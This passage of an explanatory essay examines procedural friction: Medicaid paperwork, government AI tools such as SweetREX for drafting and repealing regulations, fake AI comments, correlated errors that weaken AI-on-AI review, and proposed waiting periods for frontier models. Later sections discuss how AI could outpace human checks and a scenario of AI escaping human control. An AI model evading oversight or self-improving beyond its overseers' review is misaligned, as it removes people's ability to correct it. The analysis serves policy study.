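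The evidence that digital friction improves decisions is limited. After mobs in India killed people over false kidnapping rumours, WhatsApp restricted how widely users could forward messages. It later let users forward a message to only one chat at a time if it had already been forwarded many times. The company reported a 70% fall in the spread of such messages, but that figure includes true messages as well as false ones. Frischmann and Benesch complain that companies rarely publish studies of these measures, and warn that people may learn to ignore repeated alerts.

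In the United States, such a law would also have to survive a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. Courts are more lenient towards rules that limit when, where or how people speak, regardless of what they say, such as a ban on megaphones at night. Frischmann and Benesch think a short delay on messages between strangers could qualify. They concede that a five-second delay on all international internet traffic might not survive, partly because the government would struggle to explain why it chose five seconds instead of two.

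### A test with five questions

These cases, together with the earlier evidence on waits and second approvals, suggest five questions to ask about any added step:

1. **Who bears the cost, and whom does the step protect?** A bank customer whose payment is late may also be the person the delay saves from fraud. Be most suspicious when whoever designed the step gains from people giving up, as a company does when a customer abandons an attempt to cancel.
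2. **Can people undo the act?** If they can, correcting mistakes later may be enough. The institution should also ask whether the harm from the step itself is reversible.
3. **Does the step add information or only effort?** A nurse who calculates a dose separately may find an error. A second trip to an abortion clinic mostly adds travel if counselling by phone would provide the same information.
4. **Does the burden fall most heavily on those least able to bear it?** A puzzle that keeps automated programs off a website takes most people a few seconds but can shut out someone who cannot see it.
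5. **Does anyone measure the result?** The institution needs to count the people it stopped by mistake as well as the bad actions it prevented.

The table applies the test to the UK banks' power to hold suspicious payments and to Arkansas's monthly reports.

| Question | Holding a suspicious payment | Reporting work in Arkansas |
|---|---|---|
| Cost and protection | The customer waits, but may avoid a large loss | Enrollees do the work and risk their coverage; taxpayers may save money |
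| Reversibility | Banks recover little of the money that customers send to fraudsters | The state can stop or restore coverage later, but cannot undo a delay in care |
| Information | The bank must already suspect fraud and need time to make enquiries | Most reports could only confirm that people complied |
| Unequal burden | A hold is worst for people with urgent payments, such as house buyers | Reporting is hardest for people without internet access |
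| Measurement | Nobody has published how many genuine payments banks hold | Outside researchers measured the harm after thousands had lost coverage |

The answers should not be added into a score, because one severe harm can outweigh several small advantages. The payment hold is protective in design, since it comes before an irreversible loss and gives the bank time to gather information, but its net benefit is still unknown. The Arkansas rule was obstructive because it put many eligible people's health insurance at risk to find a few who did not comply, and it did not increase employment.

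An institution can reduce the burden of a check by searching existing records first and asking for proof only from people it cannot verify. Arkansas did this for its Medicaid work requirement, but thousands of the people who still had to report lost their coverage. A 2025 federal law makes Medicaid work requirements national from January 2027. If a state cannot verify someone, it must tell them what proof they need and then give them 30 days to supply it, according to PBS's *As states face stricter Medicaid work requirements, Nebraska is an early test*.

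Nebraska introduced Medicaid work requirements eight months early, and Galewitz (2026), in *It's the Paperwork, Not the Work, Causing Enrollees To Lose Medicaid*, reports that people there are losing coverage because of the paperwork. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that the national policy will leave 5.3 million more people uninsured by 2034, according to Fortune's *Nebraska rushed Medicaid work rules* (2026), but that total does not show how many of them will have met the requirement. States can now wait until July 2027 before they drop anyone. They could use those months to run the checks without ending anyone's coverage, then call a random sample of the people who would have lost it to find out how many were eligible.

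## Government use of AI to write, review and repeal regulations

Notice-and-comment rulemaking puts the burden of paperwork on federal agencies, whereas work requirements put it on people who need health insurance. Since 2025, some US officials have tried to give AI much of the agencies' paperwork.

### From sorting comments to cutting rules

Agencies used software to sort public comments long before they considered using it to write rules. In Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, the regulation scholar Cary Coglianese recalls that contractors used to photocopy comments, cut them up and sort the pieces by topic. Language software now does this quickly and fairly well. Officials still decide the policy, as long as the sorting doesn't hide an important objection from them.

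In the summer of 2025, The Washington Post obtained a plan from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting group. *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI* (Ascher and Lewis) reports that DOGE wanted to use AI to help repeal half of all federal regulations by January 2026 and save 93% of the working hours. Officials generally have to write a new regulation to repeal an old one, which usually takes a year (Government Executive, 2025), but the plan allowed about six months.

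DOGE does not seem to have come close. It expected agencies to send a large number of repeals to the White House for review in the autumn of 2025, but Ascher and Lewis, writing after the deadline, note that this had not yet happened. DOGE had disbanded by then, according to Aida's *Ticking the Boxes*. There seems to be no official count of the rules that agencies repealed with AI's help.

Supporters make a reasonable case for using AI to search existing regulations, although DOGE's tool went much further than that. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Trump Administration Using AI to Speed Up Deregulatory Effort After Loper Bright* argues that the federal rulebook is too large for officials to search by hand for duplicates and for rules that go beyond the law. An AI tool could show staff where to look. The foundation also concedes that a court might strike down a final rule full of errors,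 even if those errors were easy to correct.

### How SweetREX works

DOGE presented the tool, called SweetREX, to the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) in 2025. The legal group Democracy Forward later obtained the presentation and instructions through a public records request, as FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* reports. The released files, *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool*, describe this process:

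1. The AI compares each section of HUD's regulations with the law behind it and recommends keeping the section, deleting it or deleting part of it.
2. Policy staff agree or disagree in a spreadsheet. They can also exclude a section, for example because another rulemaking already covers it.
3. The AI drafts both an ordinary proposal and a direct final rule, the faster form meant for changes that nobody is likely to oppose. Staff recommend which to use, and lawyers edit the draft.
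4. After the public has commented, the AI groups the comments by argument, and lawyers select the arguments to include in the final rule.
5. The AI emails a draft of the final rule to the lawyers "within a few minutes".

The instructions make deletion the default. A reviewer who wants to keep a section that the AI would delete should write three or four sentences explaining why it is essential. Deleting a section that the AI would keep takes only about one sentence, and agreeing with the AI normally takes none. If the tool recommends deleting 400 sections and is wrong about 40 of them, a reviewer can accept all 400 deletions without writing anything, but saving those 40 sections takes up to 160 sentences.

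Besides judging whether a law requires a rule, the tool applies nine criteria that include whether the rule's costs to private parties appear to outweigh its public benefits and whether it hinders innovation. Yet the slide on what DOGE feeds into the model lists only legal texts. Without studies of costs and benefits, the model would have to judge these questions from what it learned in training.

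DOGE told HUD that HUD staff would make all the decisions. Their actual control would depend on how long they could spend on each one. The table shows DOGE's estimates of the hours legal staff need for each section of a regulation.

| Task | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting the proposal | 10 | 0.5 |
| Analysing and answering over 100,000 comments | 10 | 0.2 |
| Drafting the final rule | 10 | 0.5 |
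| Total for legal staff | 30 | 1.2 |

FedScoop gives totals for legal and policy staff together of 36 hours without AI and 2.4 with it. Those totals match the slide's headline claims of a 15-fold increase in output and a 93% saving. The extra 6 hours without AI and 1.2 with it are presumably for policy staff, who decide what to keep. FedScoop describes the totals as time spent on comments alone, but the slide also covers research and drafting.

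The estimates are hard to believe even without AI. Ten hours for 100,000 comments allows about a third of a second per comment, and 12 minutes allows less than a hundredth of a second. Many comments in a large campaign are copies of the same letter, but somebody still has to find and consider the others. A former Labor Department employee told FedScoop that DOGE's assumptions were "wildly incorrect" because the work often took weeks, even for rules that the department wanted to issue quickly.

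The documents do not show whether HUD repealed any rule through SweetREX, and HUD's public inventory of its AI uses doesn't list the tool. *FAR from the APA*, an article on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, Notice & Comment, says DOGE used SweetREX to review more than a thousand sections of HUD's regulations. It adds that DOGE reportedly used the tool to write all the repeals at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates lenders. If that report is right, SweetREX affected rules at one agency even though the government-wide plan failed.

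### "Good enough" rules for transport

The Department of Transportation planned to use Google's Gemini to write new rules. ProPublica reported the plan in January 2026, based on department records and interviews with six employees. Gregory Zerzan, the department's chief lawyer, told colleagues that getting a draft rule out of Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes. He wanted rules to go from an idea to a complete draft, ready for White House review, in 30 days. "We want good enough," he said, adding that the department did not need perfect rules or even very good ones.

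Officials' main reason was speed. At a demonstration in December 2025, a presenter told more than 100 employees that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the writing. He also called most of a rule's preamble "word salad", one employee recalled. But an agency uses the preamble to give its reasons and answer objections, and a court reviewing the rule will look for both. When the presenter asked Gemini for a sample proposal, it produced a document that looked right but seemed to lack the regulation's text, another employee said.

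Employees objected that rule-writing requires years of experience with the subject and the law, and that mistakes could lead to injuries and deaths. The department's rules cover aircraft, gas pipelines and trains that carry toxic chemicals. Mike Horton, its former acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to having a high school intern write the rules. The department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since President Trump returned to office, including more than 100 lawyers. The losses strengthen its reason for using AI but leave fewer people to catch the AI's mistakes.

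Settling for "good enough" is sometimes right, because people can also die while a useful rule is delayed. Suppose a rail safety rule would prevent 20 deaths a year. If using AI brings it into force a year earlier than careful drafting would, it saves 20 lives. If a drafting mistake instead leads a court to strike the rule down, and the department finishes two years later than it would have with careful drafting, 40 more people die. On these numbers, the faster method is better only if it adds less than a one-in-three risk of this happening. The calculation leaves out the worse possibility that a dangerous mistake survives and takes effect.

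An employee briefed on the matter told ProPublica that the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which it had not yet published. Zerzan called the department the first agency fully able to draft rules this way. Two senior technology officials in the administration doubted this claim, and one described such statements as marketing. The department's 2026 rule on its own procedures, however, adds steps for the costliest regulations.

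### Checking the AI's work

More agencies use AI to read comments than to write rules. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses it to judge whether each commenter supports a proposal, opposes it or is neutral, according to *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (Lee, 2026). The Transportation Department uses it to sort comments and detect their tone. The Environmental Protection Agency also plans to sort comments with AI, but says people will supervise every stage.

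Measuring support for a proposal is a poor substitute for reading the arguments, because an agency has to answer significant objections however few people raise them. One engineer's comment showing that a required brake fails in cold weather matters more than 10,000 comments that simply support the proposal. An agency could also use the software to avoid criticism. Government Executive quotes a civil rights lawyer who warns that officials could tell an AI tool to ignore every comment that mentions race or gender.

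In the April 2026 essay *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, Ascher suggests treating AI like a hard-working junior employee whose work a manager must check. A lawyer can easily check an AI system's claim that a rule complies with one court decision, but not that it complies with every relevant decision. Ascher argues that agencies should not use AI where checking the answer takes as much work as producing it. Summarizing comments may be one such use, because the obvious way to find an objection the summary missed is to read all the comments.

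Ascher proposes two tests that require less work. An agency could run the AI on comments from an old rulemaking and compare the results with its own earlier analysis, or check whether the AI's summary of new comments covers a sample of comments that staff consider important. In 2025 the UK government ran a similar test of an AI tool called Consult, which sorted more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures. Officials also reviewed every response themselves, and the government reported that the two analyses mostly agreed and ranked the themes in nearly the same order. This is encouraging evidence that the tool can find common themes, but little evidence that it would notice a decisive point that only one person makes.

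Some governments use AI to look for rules to cut, as DOGE did. In July 2025, Virginia's governor, Glenn Youngkin, ordered that AI scan the state's regulations and guidance for duplication and conflicts with the law. The US Treasury has reported a tool that can identify regulations to repeal and draft the documents for repealing them.

Ascher argues that agencies should produce no more AI text than their staff can properly review. If a legal office can check 10 drafts a month and AI produces 100, either 90 drafts wait or the office approves some without real review. Staff cuts make the second outcome more likely. At an event in October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT security lead at the Department of Agriculture, said that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because the department no longer had the resources. He wanted AI agents to do the work and report back, with minimal access and continuous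 monitoring (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). Rojas was talking about IT work, not rulemaking, but agencies that write rules have lost staff too. An official from another agency at the same event still favoured human involvement.

### Must a person do the reasoning?

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 allows an agency to issue a rule only after considering public comments, and courts strike down rules that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". The Act doesn't mention AI, and legal scholars disagree about whether it requires a person to think the problem through or only requires the published explanation to make sense.

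Ascher and Lewis think the law plausibly requires substantial human involvement. Courts already expect an agency that relies on a computer model to explain the model's assumptions and defend its methods. By the same logic, an agency that uses AI would have to explain how it chose and prompted the system, how it tested the answers, and why it trusts them. A federal appeals court has insisted that responsibility for a policy decision remain "with the agency rather than the computer". Ascher and Lewis argue that an official who approves an AI system's choice after a few minutes has not really considered it.

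Jones and Ünel, in *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?*, expect courts to be more permissive. They argue that nothing in the Act bans AI, and that a judge will normally ask whether the final rule considers the evidence, the alternatives and the main objections. If it does, the judge is unlikely to investigate how the agency wrote it. Agencies already pay contractors to read and summarise comments. Jones and Ünel still advise officials to choose between several options set out by the AI, because adopting a single AI proposal without further explanation would suggest that nobody considered alternatives.

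Aida argues for keeping people involved because writing a reply to a critic can expose a weakness in one's own position, much as teachers discover gaps in their knowledge when they try to explain something. If AI writes the reply, the agency can satisfy every formal requirement without anyone having that experience. The final rule might even answer more comments in more detail than before. Aida also points out that an employee ordered to rebut every criticism may start to have doubts while writing. An AI system told to "rebut and reject all critical comments" is less likely to object.

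Critics of rulemaking reply that officials often make up their minds before they ask for comments, so little may be lost if AI writes the responses. Aida accepts that this may be true of some agencies but thinks AI would make the problem worse. She adds that easier compliance would weaken the case for simplifying the procedure. Agencies could then keep all the existing steps while doing even less of the thinking those steps are meant to produce.

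Some of these arguments will weaken as AI improves. Ascher and Lewis rely partly on the tendency of models to invent facts and on the limited amount of text that a model can consider at once, and better models will have these problems less often. Aida accepts that AI may eventually predict some things better than officials can, such as which drugs are too dangerous to sell. She suggests that testing the AI system would then be more useful than answering public comments. But accuracy doesn't settle who should choose between competing goals. An AI system may correctly estimate that a rule would save 20 lives and cost $300 million a year, but someone still has to decide whether the rule is worth it and answer for the decision.

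### Finding out that AI wrote a rule

Anyone who wants to challenge a rule because AI wrote it first has to know that AI was used. Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026) summarises an article by Bridget Dooling, a law professor who used to work in the White House office that reviews regulations. Dooling writes that US agencies now use AI to write regulations but don't acknowledge it in specific cases, and that readers may not be able to recognise AI text. Courts also presume that officials have done their jobs properly, so a challenger needs evidence of misuse before a judge will look behind the published explanation, but the agency holds most of that evidence.

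No court seems to have decided yet whether a regulation is invalid because AI wrote it. The closest ruling, *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (McMahon, 2026), concerns DOGE's cancellation in April 2025 of more than 1,400 humanities grants worth over $100 million. According to the ruling, a DOGE employee gave ChatGPT short descriptions of the projects and asked whether each one related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), without defining the term. ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced building codes.

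The agency's acting chairman, whose name was on the cancellation letters, did not know that DOGE had used ChatGPT. He asked DOGE to spare grants whose stated reasons showed no link to DEI, but DOGE overruled him. His signature looked like independent approval, but he had no power to refuse.

The use of ChatGPT became public only because grant recipients sued. The government first gave the court 27 documents, none of which mentioned AI. After the judge ordered a fuller record and allowed the plaintiffs to seek evidence, the government produced about 3,700 more. In May 2026, the judge ruled that the cancellations violated the Constitution and that DOGE had no authority to make them. The government had argued that ChatGPT caused any discrimination in the classifications. According to SDNY Blog, the judge replied that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument" and that using it did not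 excuse the government.

The ruling suggests that agencies will have to answer for what their AI systems produce, but it doesn't decide whether a person must do the reasoning in a rulemaking. An AI-written rule could also be harder to expose. The judge ordered more documents partly because the first 27 did not explain how anyone had chosen the grants, and a regulation with a long, orderly preamble would have no such obvious gap.

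Judges can still order agencies to reveal their use of AI. *Order on Motion to Complete the Administrative Record* (Young, 2025) granted a request from researchers and health groups to complete the record on AI use in another dispute over grants. Young made the same order in a case brought by Massachusetts. Both orders are very short and set no general rule for when other challengers can get this information.

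Members of the public can also ask about an agency's use of AI before a rule is final. In *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking*, Ascher describes a commenter on a proposed rule about federal employees who asked which AI product the agency had used, if any, what prompts it had entered, what answers it had received and how staff had checked them. Ascher argues that an agency probably has to give a reasoned response to such a comment, though it may not have to disclose everything. The prompts would be especially useful because they would show whether officials had asked for a fair summary of the objections or a rebuttal of all of them.

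Agencies may face less legal risk if they don't disclose their use of AI. Jones and Ünel recommend disclosure, but they also say that learning about AI use could turn an already suspicious judge against a rule. Requiring disclosure for every rule would remove the advantage of secrecy, at least among agencies that complied.

Agencies also can't disclose prompts that nobody kept. In August 2026, the National Archives told agencies to keep AI material that they rely on in making decisions or circulate to others. Will (2026), in *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*, reports that agencies need not keep material used for "personal convenience", such as unused answers. Each agency is mainly responsible for deciding what it must keep. An official could therefore ask an AI system the same question ten times, use the answer that supports the policy and delete the other nine.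 Ramzanali and Mullins (2026), in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, warn that agencies that fail to create records of their AI use effectively shield their decisions from oversight.

An agency that keeps every prompt may still know little about the AI system it used. SweetREX runs mainly on Gemini, and agencies usually buy such products under purchasing rules for ordinary commercial goods. Notice & Comment explains that these rules limit an agency's power to demand information that other customers don't get, such as how the company trained the model. It recommends that agencies use a slower purchasing procedure for AI used in rulemaking, so they can negotiate for this information before they buy.

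## What AI does to delays, paperwork and independent approval

With SweetREX and the Gemini plan, officials tried to cut the time agencies spend drafting. Commenters and applicants can use the same kind of software, and reviewers can use it to decide what to approve. AI first weakens the friction that comes from the effort a procedure takes. A waiting period stays the same length, but reviewers may have less time for each case within it. The second approver may be another AI system that makes the same mistakes as the first.

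### Cheaper comments and forms

Suppose an advocacy group wants 10,000 differently worded letters opposing a regulation. Volunteers who spend 20 minutes on each need about 3,300 hours, while an AI system can write them all in a day. Unless the agency also automates, its staff still need 500 hours to read the letters at three minutes each.

In 2019, Max Weiss, then a student at Harvard, tested whether fake public comments could get onto a federal website and pass as real. His program, which used a language model far weaker than today's, submitted 1,001 comments about Idaho's plans for Medicaid. They made up more than half of all the comments until he withdrew them. When Weiss asked people to tell the program's comments from human ones, they did no better than chance. He did not measure whether the fake comments would have changed the decision.

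Mass deception was possible before AI. In 2021 New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 proposal to repeal internet regulations were fake. One college student had used automated software to send 7.7 million of them. Agencies can often spot such campaigns because the comments repeat the same wording, and AI removes that clue by writing each comment differently.

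Fake letters can change the result if an agency counts comments as votes. They matter less if the agency looks for arguments, though they can still make a useful one harder to find. A long, careful letter used to be a rough sign of how much the writer cared, since few people would spend an evening writing about something that didn't affect them. AI can now write such a letter, so it is weaker evidence that someone cares.

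AI could also make comments more useful. Businesses had more influence in Yackee and Yackee's study, possibly because their comments contained more technical detail. A tenants' group could now use an AI system to supply that kind of detail. This benefit is plausible, but the study is too old to have measured it.

When the effort was sludge, reducing it is a gain. Nobody loses any protection, for instance, when applicants can read a form in their own language. Gao, in *Friction Is a Feature, an Interview with Bruce Schneier*, says that language barriers keep people from using public services and taking part in politics. The European Union, with 24 official languages, has invested in machine translation, and Canada's government has built its own translation system.

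AI will not remove every burden of this kind. An assistant that filled in monthly reports could have kept some people in Arkansas on Medicaid, but not those who had never heard of the work requirement or had no internet access. An agency that no longer trusts written applications might also require an in-person interview, a burden AI can't remove. The closure of Social Security offices showed that such a change can deter many eligible people.

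### Deadlines met with less reading

Suppose five reviewers have a combined 750 working hours a month. If agencies send them 25 rules a month, they can spend 30 hours on each. If AI drafting raises the number to 250, they can spend only 3 hours on each, though they may still meet every deadline. To see how this could affect quality, suppose also that one rule in ten contains a serious fault, and that every three hours of review gives the reviewers a one-in-four chance of finding it if they haven't already.

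| | 25 rules a month | 250 rules a month |
|---|---|---|
| Review time for each rule | 30 hours | 3 hours |
| Rules with a serious fault | 2.5 | 25 |
| Chance of missing each fault | 5.6% | 75% |
| Faults missed each month | 0.14 | 18.75 |

The office goes from missing one serious fault every seven months to missing almost 19 a month. Ten times as many rules lead to more than 130 times as many missed faults, because the office has more faults to find and less time to find each one. A report on whether the office met its deadlines would show no change. The hours come from division, but the catch rate is invented, and a real office might find most faults in the first hour.

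Reviewers can use AI too. If it let them work three times as fast, they would miss about 42% of the faults, or 10 to 11 a month. They would have to work ten times as fast to get back to where they started.

During a wait, AI can also find problems that people would not have had time to look for. In November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, said it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the delay helped the company move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, adds that Anthropic's own models found many of the issues. The count doesn't show how many were serious, or how many the company would have found without the delay.

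During a public comment period, AI could group objections and find contradictions in a draft. Someone waiting to sign a loan could ask it to compare the terms with other offers. People in the experiments on informed waiting did their own thinking, so those results don't show whether reading an AI summary would work as well.

### Second opinions that repeat the first

An institution that is short of reviewers may ask a second AI system to check the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random among the wrong answers. In a set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some overlap is natural because some wrong answers are tempting to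 anybody. But the more accurate two models were, the more their errors overlapped, even when they came from different companies. Two of the best systems may therefore be poor independent checks on each other.

Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers with the same vacancy, each interviewing its top-ranked quarter of applicants. If the rankings were unrelated, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Many of those people may have been unsuited to the job, so shared errors explain only part of the gap. Still, an applicant whom one model wrongly rejects cannot count on an independent judgement from the next employer.

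Researchers can convert this overlap into a number of effective votes:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of reviewers and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies to judge how one sentence relates to another, for example whether it follows from it or contradicts it. In the main test, the average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. However many similar models an institution added, the total would never exceed about 2.6.

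When all nine models gave the same answer, it was right 91% of the time. Nine independent models of the same accuracy would almost never be unanimous and wrong, so an official who sees nine approvals could easily be overconfident. Kohli counted an answer as right if it matched the most common answer among 100 people, who often disagreed, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings. People also share mistakes, but less so in this test, where human annotators had between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes by the same measure.

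The strongest models may be the most likely to make the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, choose the better of two answers in 400 cases. Each was right at least 91% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together were worth only 1.4 independent votes. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an even higher average error correlation of 0.77 among three older models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people.

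Legal questions are closer to an approving official's work. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. The models that got a question wrong agreed on the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. The vote did worse partly because the panel included weak models, the worst of which scored 58%.

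Yet on 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right. An institution could therefore learn more by investigating disagreements than by counting votes. This would take a lot of human work, since the models disagreed on about two-thirds of the questions.

### Approvers who defer, and approvers who are not there

A person who approves an AI system's work adds a second judgement only if they are prepared to disagree with it. The experiments on delaying AI advice found that people often accept wrong suggestions, and expertise only partly protects against this. In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify mammograms after seeing what they believed were an AI system's suggestions. The least experienced were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced were right about 82% and 46% of the time. Like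 the second nurse in a primed check, these radiologists were given an answer before they worked out their own.

Relying on AI may also make people worse at checking it. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish clinics that had started using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In procedures without the AI, doctors found a precancerous growth in 28% of patients before its introduction and 22% afterwards. The study was not randomized, so other changes at the clinics may explain some of the fall.

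Manrique and colleagues note that lawyers and judges in several countries have pasted AI text into briefs and rulings without checking it, including references to laws and cases that don't exist. A lawyer's signature on a brief is supposed to mean that someone has checked the references. In the researchers' own test, only about half of the legal provisions that AI models cited were correct, but the models had no internet access, so systems that can look up the law should do better.

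AI can also impersonate the second person whose approval is meant to be an independent check. In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, received a message, apparently from the firm's chief financial officer, about a secret transaction. The employee suspected fraud at first, but then joined a video call in which the finance chief and several colleagues were all deepfakes, AI imitations of their faces and voices. The employee made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million, about US$25 million, and discovered the fraud only after contacting head office.

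The same criminals controlled every face on this call, so the agreement of several colleagues, normally good evidence that a payment is genuine, was no stronger than the agreement of one. An independent check had to come from outside the call, such as telephoning the finance chief on a number already in the company's directory. One fraud does not show how often such calls succeed, but it shows that recognising a colleague's face and voice is no longer enough to confirm their consent.

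### How slow should government be?

In The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance*, the law professor Michael Livermore argues that free societies depend on friction from officials who argue with each other, question orders and delay decisions they oppose. An AI system would carry out its orders without this friction, so replacing officials with AI could concentrate power in a few hands. Livermore doesn't think a "human in the loop" is enough if that means isolated workers clicking "approve". The acting chairman who signed the humanities grant cancellations without the power to refuse is an example of what he fears.

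Livermore would still allow AI in some areas. Albania's government has announced that an AI system will choose the winners of all its supply contracts, worth more than $1 billion a year, to stop corruption. He considers this defensible because corruption there is a recognised problem, but warns that it could also stop officials from using contracts to bring new communities into politics. Gao likewise calls friction a pillar of democracy but accepts that some of it only shuts people out.

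This argument rests on political theory and constitutional history. An obvious difficulty is that officials can stall good orders as easily as bad ones, just as senators blocked laws against lynching that a majority supported.

Others worry more that government is too slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, a talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. He points out that AI models took only four years to go from barely writing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. At that pace of change, the toxic air rules that took the EPA five and a half years would have covered technology that nobody used any more.

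These two positions conflict less than they seem to. Livermore wants people inside government to be able to refuse, and a refusal can be quick. South Korea's National Assembly, for example, took about two and a half hours to reject martial law. Amodei objects to how long governments take to make any rule. A legislature could cut months of drafting and review from a procedure and still leave several people with the power to refuse.

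### A waiting period for AI models

Governments could also slow the technology down. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), in June 2026 Anthropic said the world should have the option to slow or pause AI development, while its rival OpenAI said democratic governments must ultimately set the rules. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a possible law for companies that build the most advanced models.

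The plan includes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a new and significantly more capable model to improve future models. A government agency could make the wait much longer. This is meant to prevent a chain in which each model builds the next before anyone understands it. Amodei says AI cannot yet build its successors without people but may be able to soon. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, found that Anthropic's models were already improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

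The plan combines all three kinds of friction. Companies would have to write risk assessments, give outside evaluators almost the same access as employees, and leave the model unused for 60 days. The combination matters because the wait improves safety only if someone tests the model during that time and can extend the wait if the results are bad.

Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on making later models more capable, though safety and security teams may use it. The recommended wait is 60 to 90 days, and The Straits Times links the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. A law that bound every company would remove some of that pressure, because no domestic rival could use the time to get ahead.

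Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, supports waiting periods but wants longer ones. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and a 14-day wait by about two weeks. These are middle estimates from a forecasting model with very wide uncertainty. The two-month figure also generously assumes that the wait would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement. Lifland thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development and an international agreement.

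The mathematician Olle Häggström does a simpler calculation in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He supposes that six more generations of models would be enough for AI to escape human control, so waiting 14 days for each would gain only 84 days. This assumes no progress during the waits, which Häggström calls optimistic. Lifland's lower estimate may be more realistic, since researchers could keep working with the previous model. Häggström wants companies that might destroy the world to stop, whatever their competitors do.

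President Trump has warned that tighter safety rules could give China an advantage, Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* reports. Amodei rejects a complete pause partly because, he says, authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. According to Parekh, Amodei puts the US lead over China at rarely more than six to twelve months. A two-month delay would use up a third of a six-month lead. Lifland instead concludes from the short lead that the United States should try to negotiate a slowdown with China.

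**Protection for big companies.** David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his argument that large companies can absorb the fixed costs while makers of small custom models cannot. This is a stronger objection to audits and risk assessments than to the wait, which needs little paperwork. Parekh says the plan would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so most small developers would be exempt. That exemption also carries a risk, because safety advocates point out that people can download smaller models and remove their safeguards.

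After Anthropic's statement in June, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he didn't think it was a genuine call to slow down, and that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown. Anthropic has since delayed its own training, which is some evidence against the first claim. The second is harder to dismiss. VandeHei and Allen note that there were no new laws 11 weeks after Amodei first called for a slowdown in September and other AI leaders backed him. On the day Amodei published his second essay, OpenAI's leaders also asked for shared limits that companies could exceed only after proving their safeguards.

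If a law required the wait only for models with "significantly greater" capabilities, a company could make many small improvements and argue that none of them required a wait. The exemption for safety work would need policing too, since a better tool for finding errors in code can also speed up the research that the wait is meant to slow.

### Design options and their costs

An institution that wants to keep its safeguards could limit how many submissions it handles. If the five reviewers insisted on at least 15 hours for each rule, they could review 50 a month. When agencies sent 250, the other 200 would wait, and whoever chose the first 50 would gain a lot of power. Limiting public comments is harder to justify. A cap of one per person requires proof of identity, which could deter people who lack documents or fear retaliation. Using AI to group similar comments is less restrictive, though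 it can hide an unusual objection.

Institutions could also require a named official to explain each approval in their own words, including the best argument against approving. At 15 minutes for each of 250 rules, this would take about 62 hours, or 8% of the reviewers' time. Officials could get AI to write the explanation, so a supervisor would need to question some of them in person about what they had signed. However, an official who expects blame for a bad approval, but not for a needless refusal, will refuse too often.

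When different AI systems draft and review proposals, choosing the second system involves a trade-off. The table uses the error rates and correlations that Hossain and colleagues measured to estimate the results of requiring both systems to approve a proposal. It assumes that each system is as likely to misjudge a good proposal as a bad one. The last row is a hypothetical ideal.

| Second reviewer | Bad proposals that pass | Good proposals blocked |
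|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 8% |
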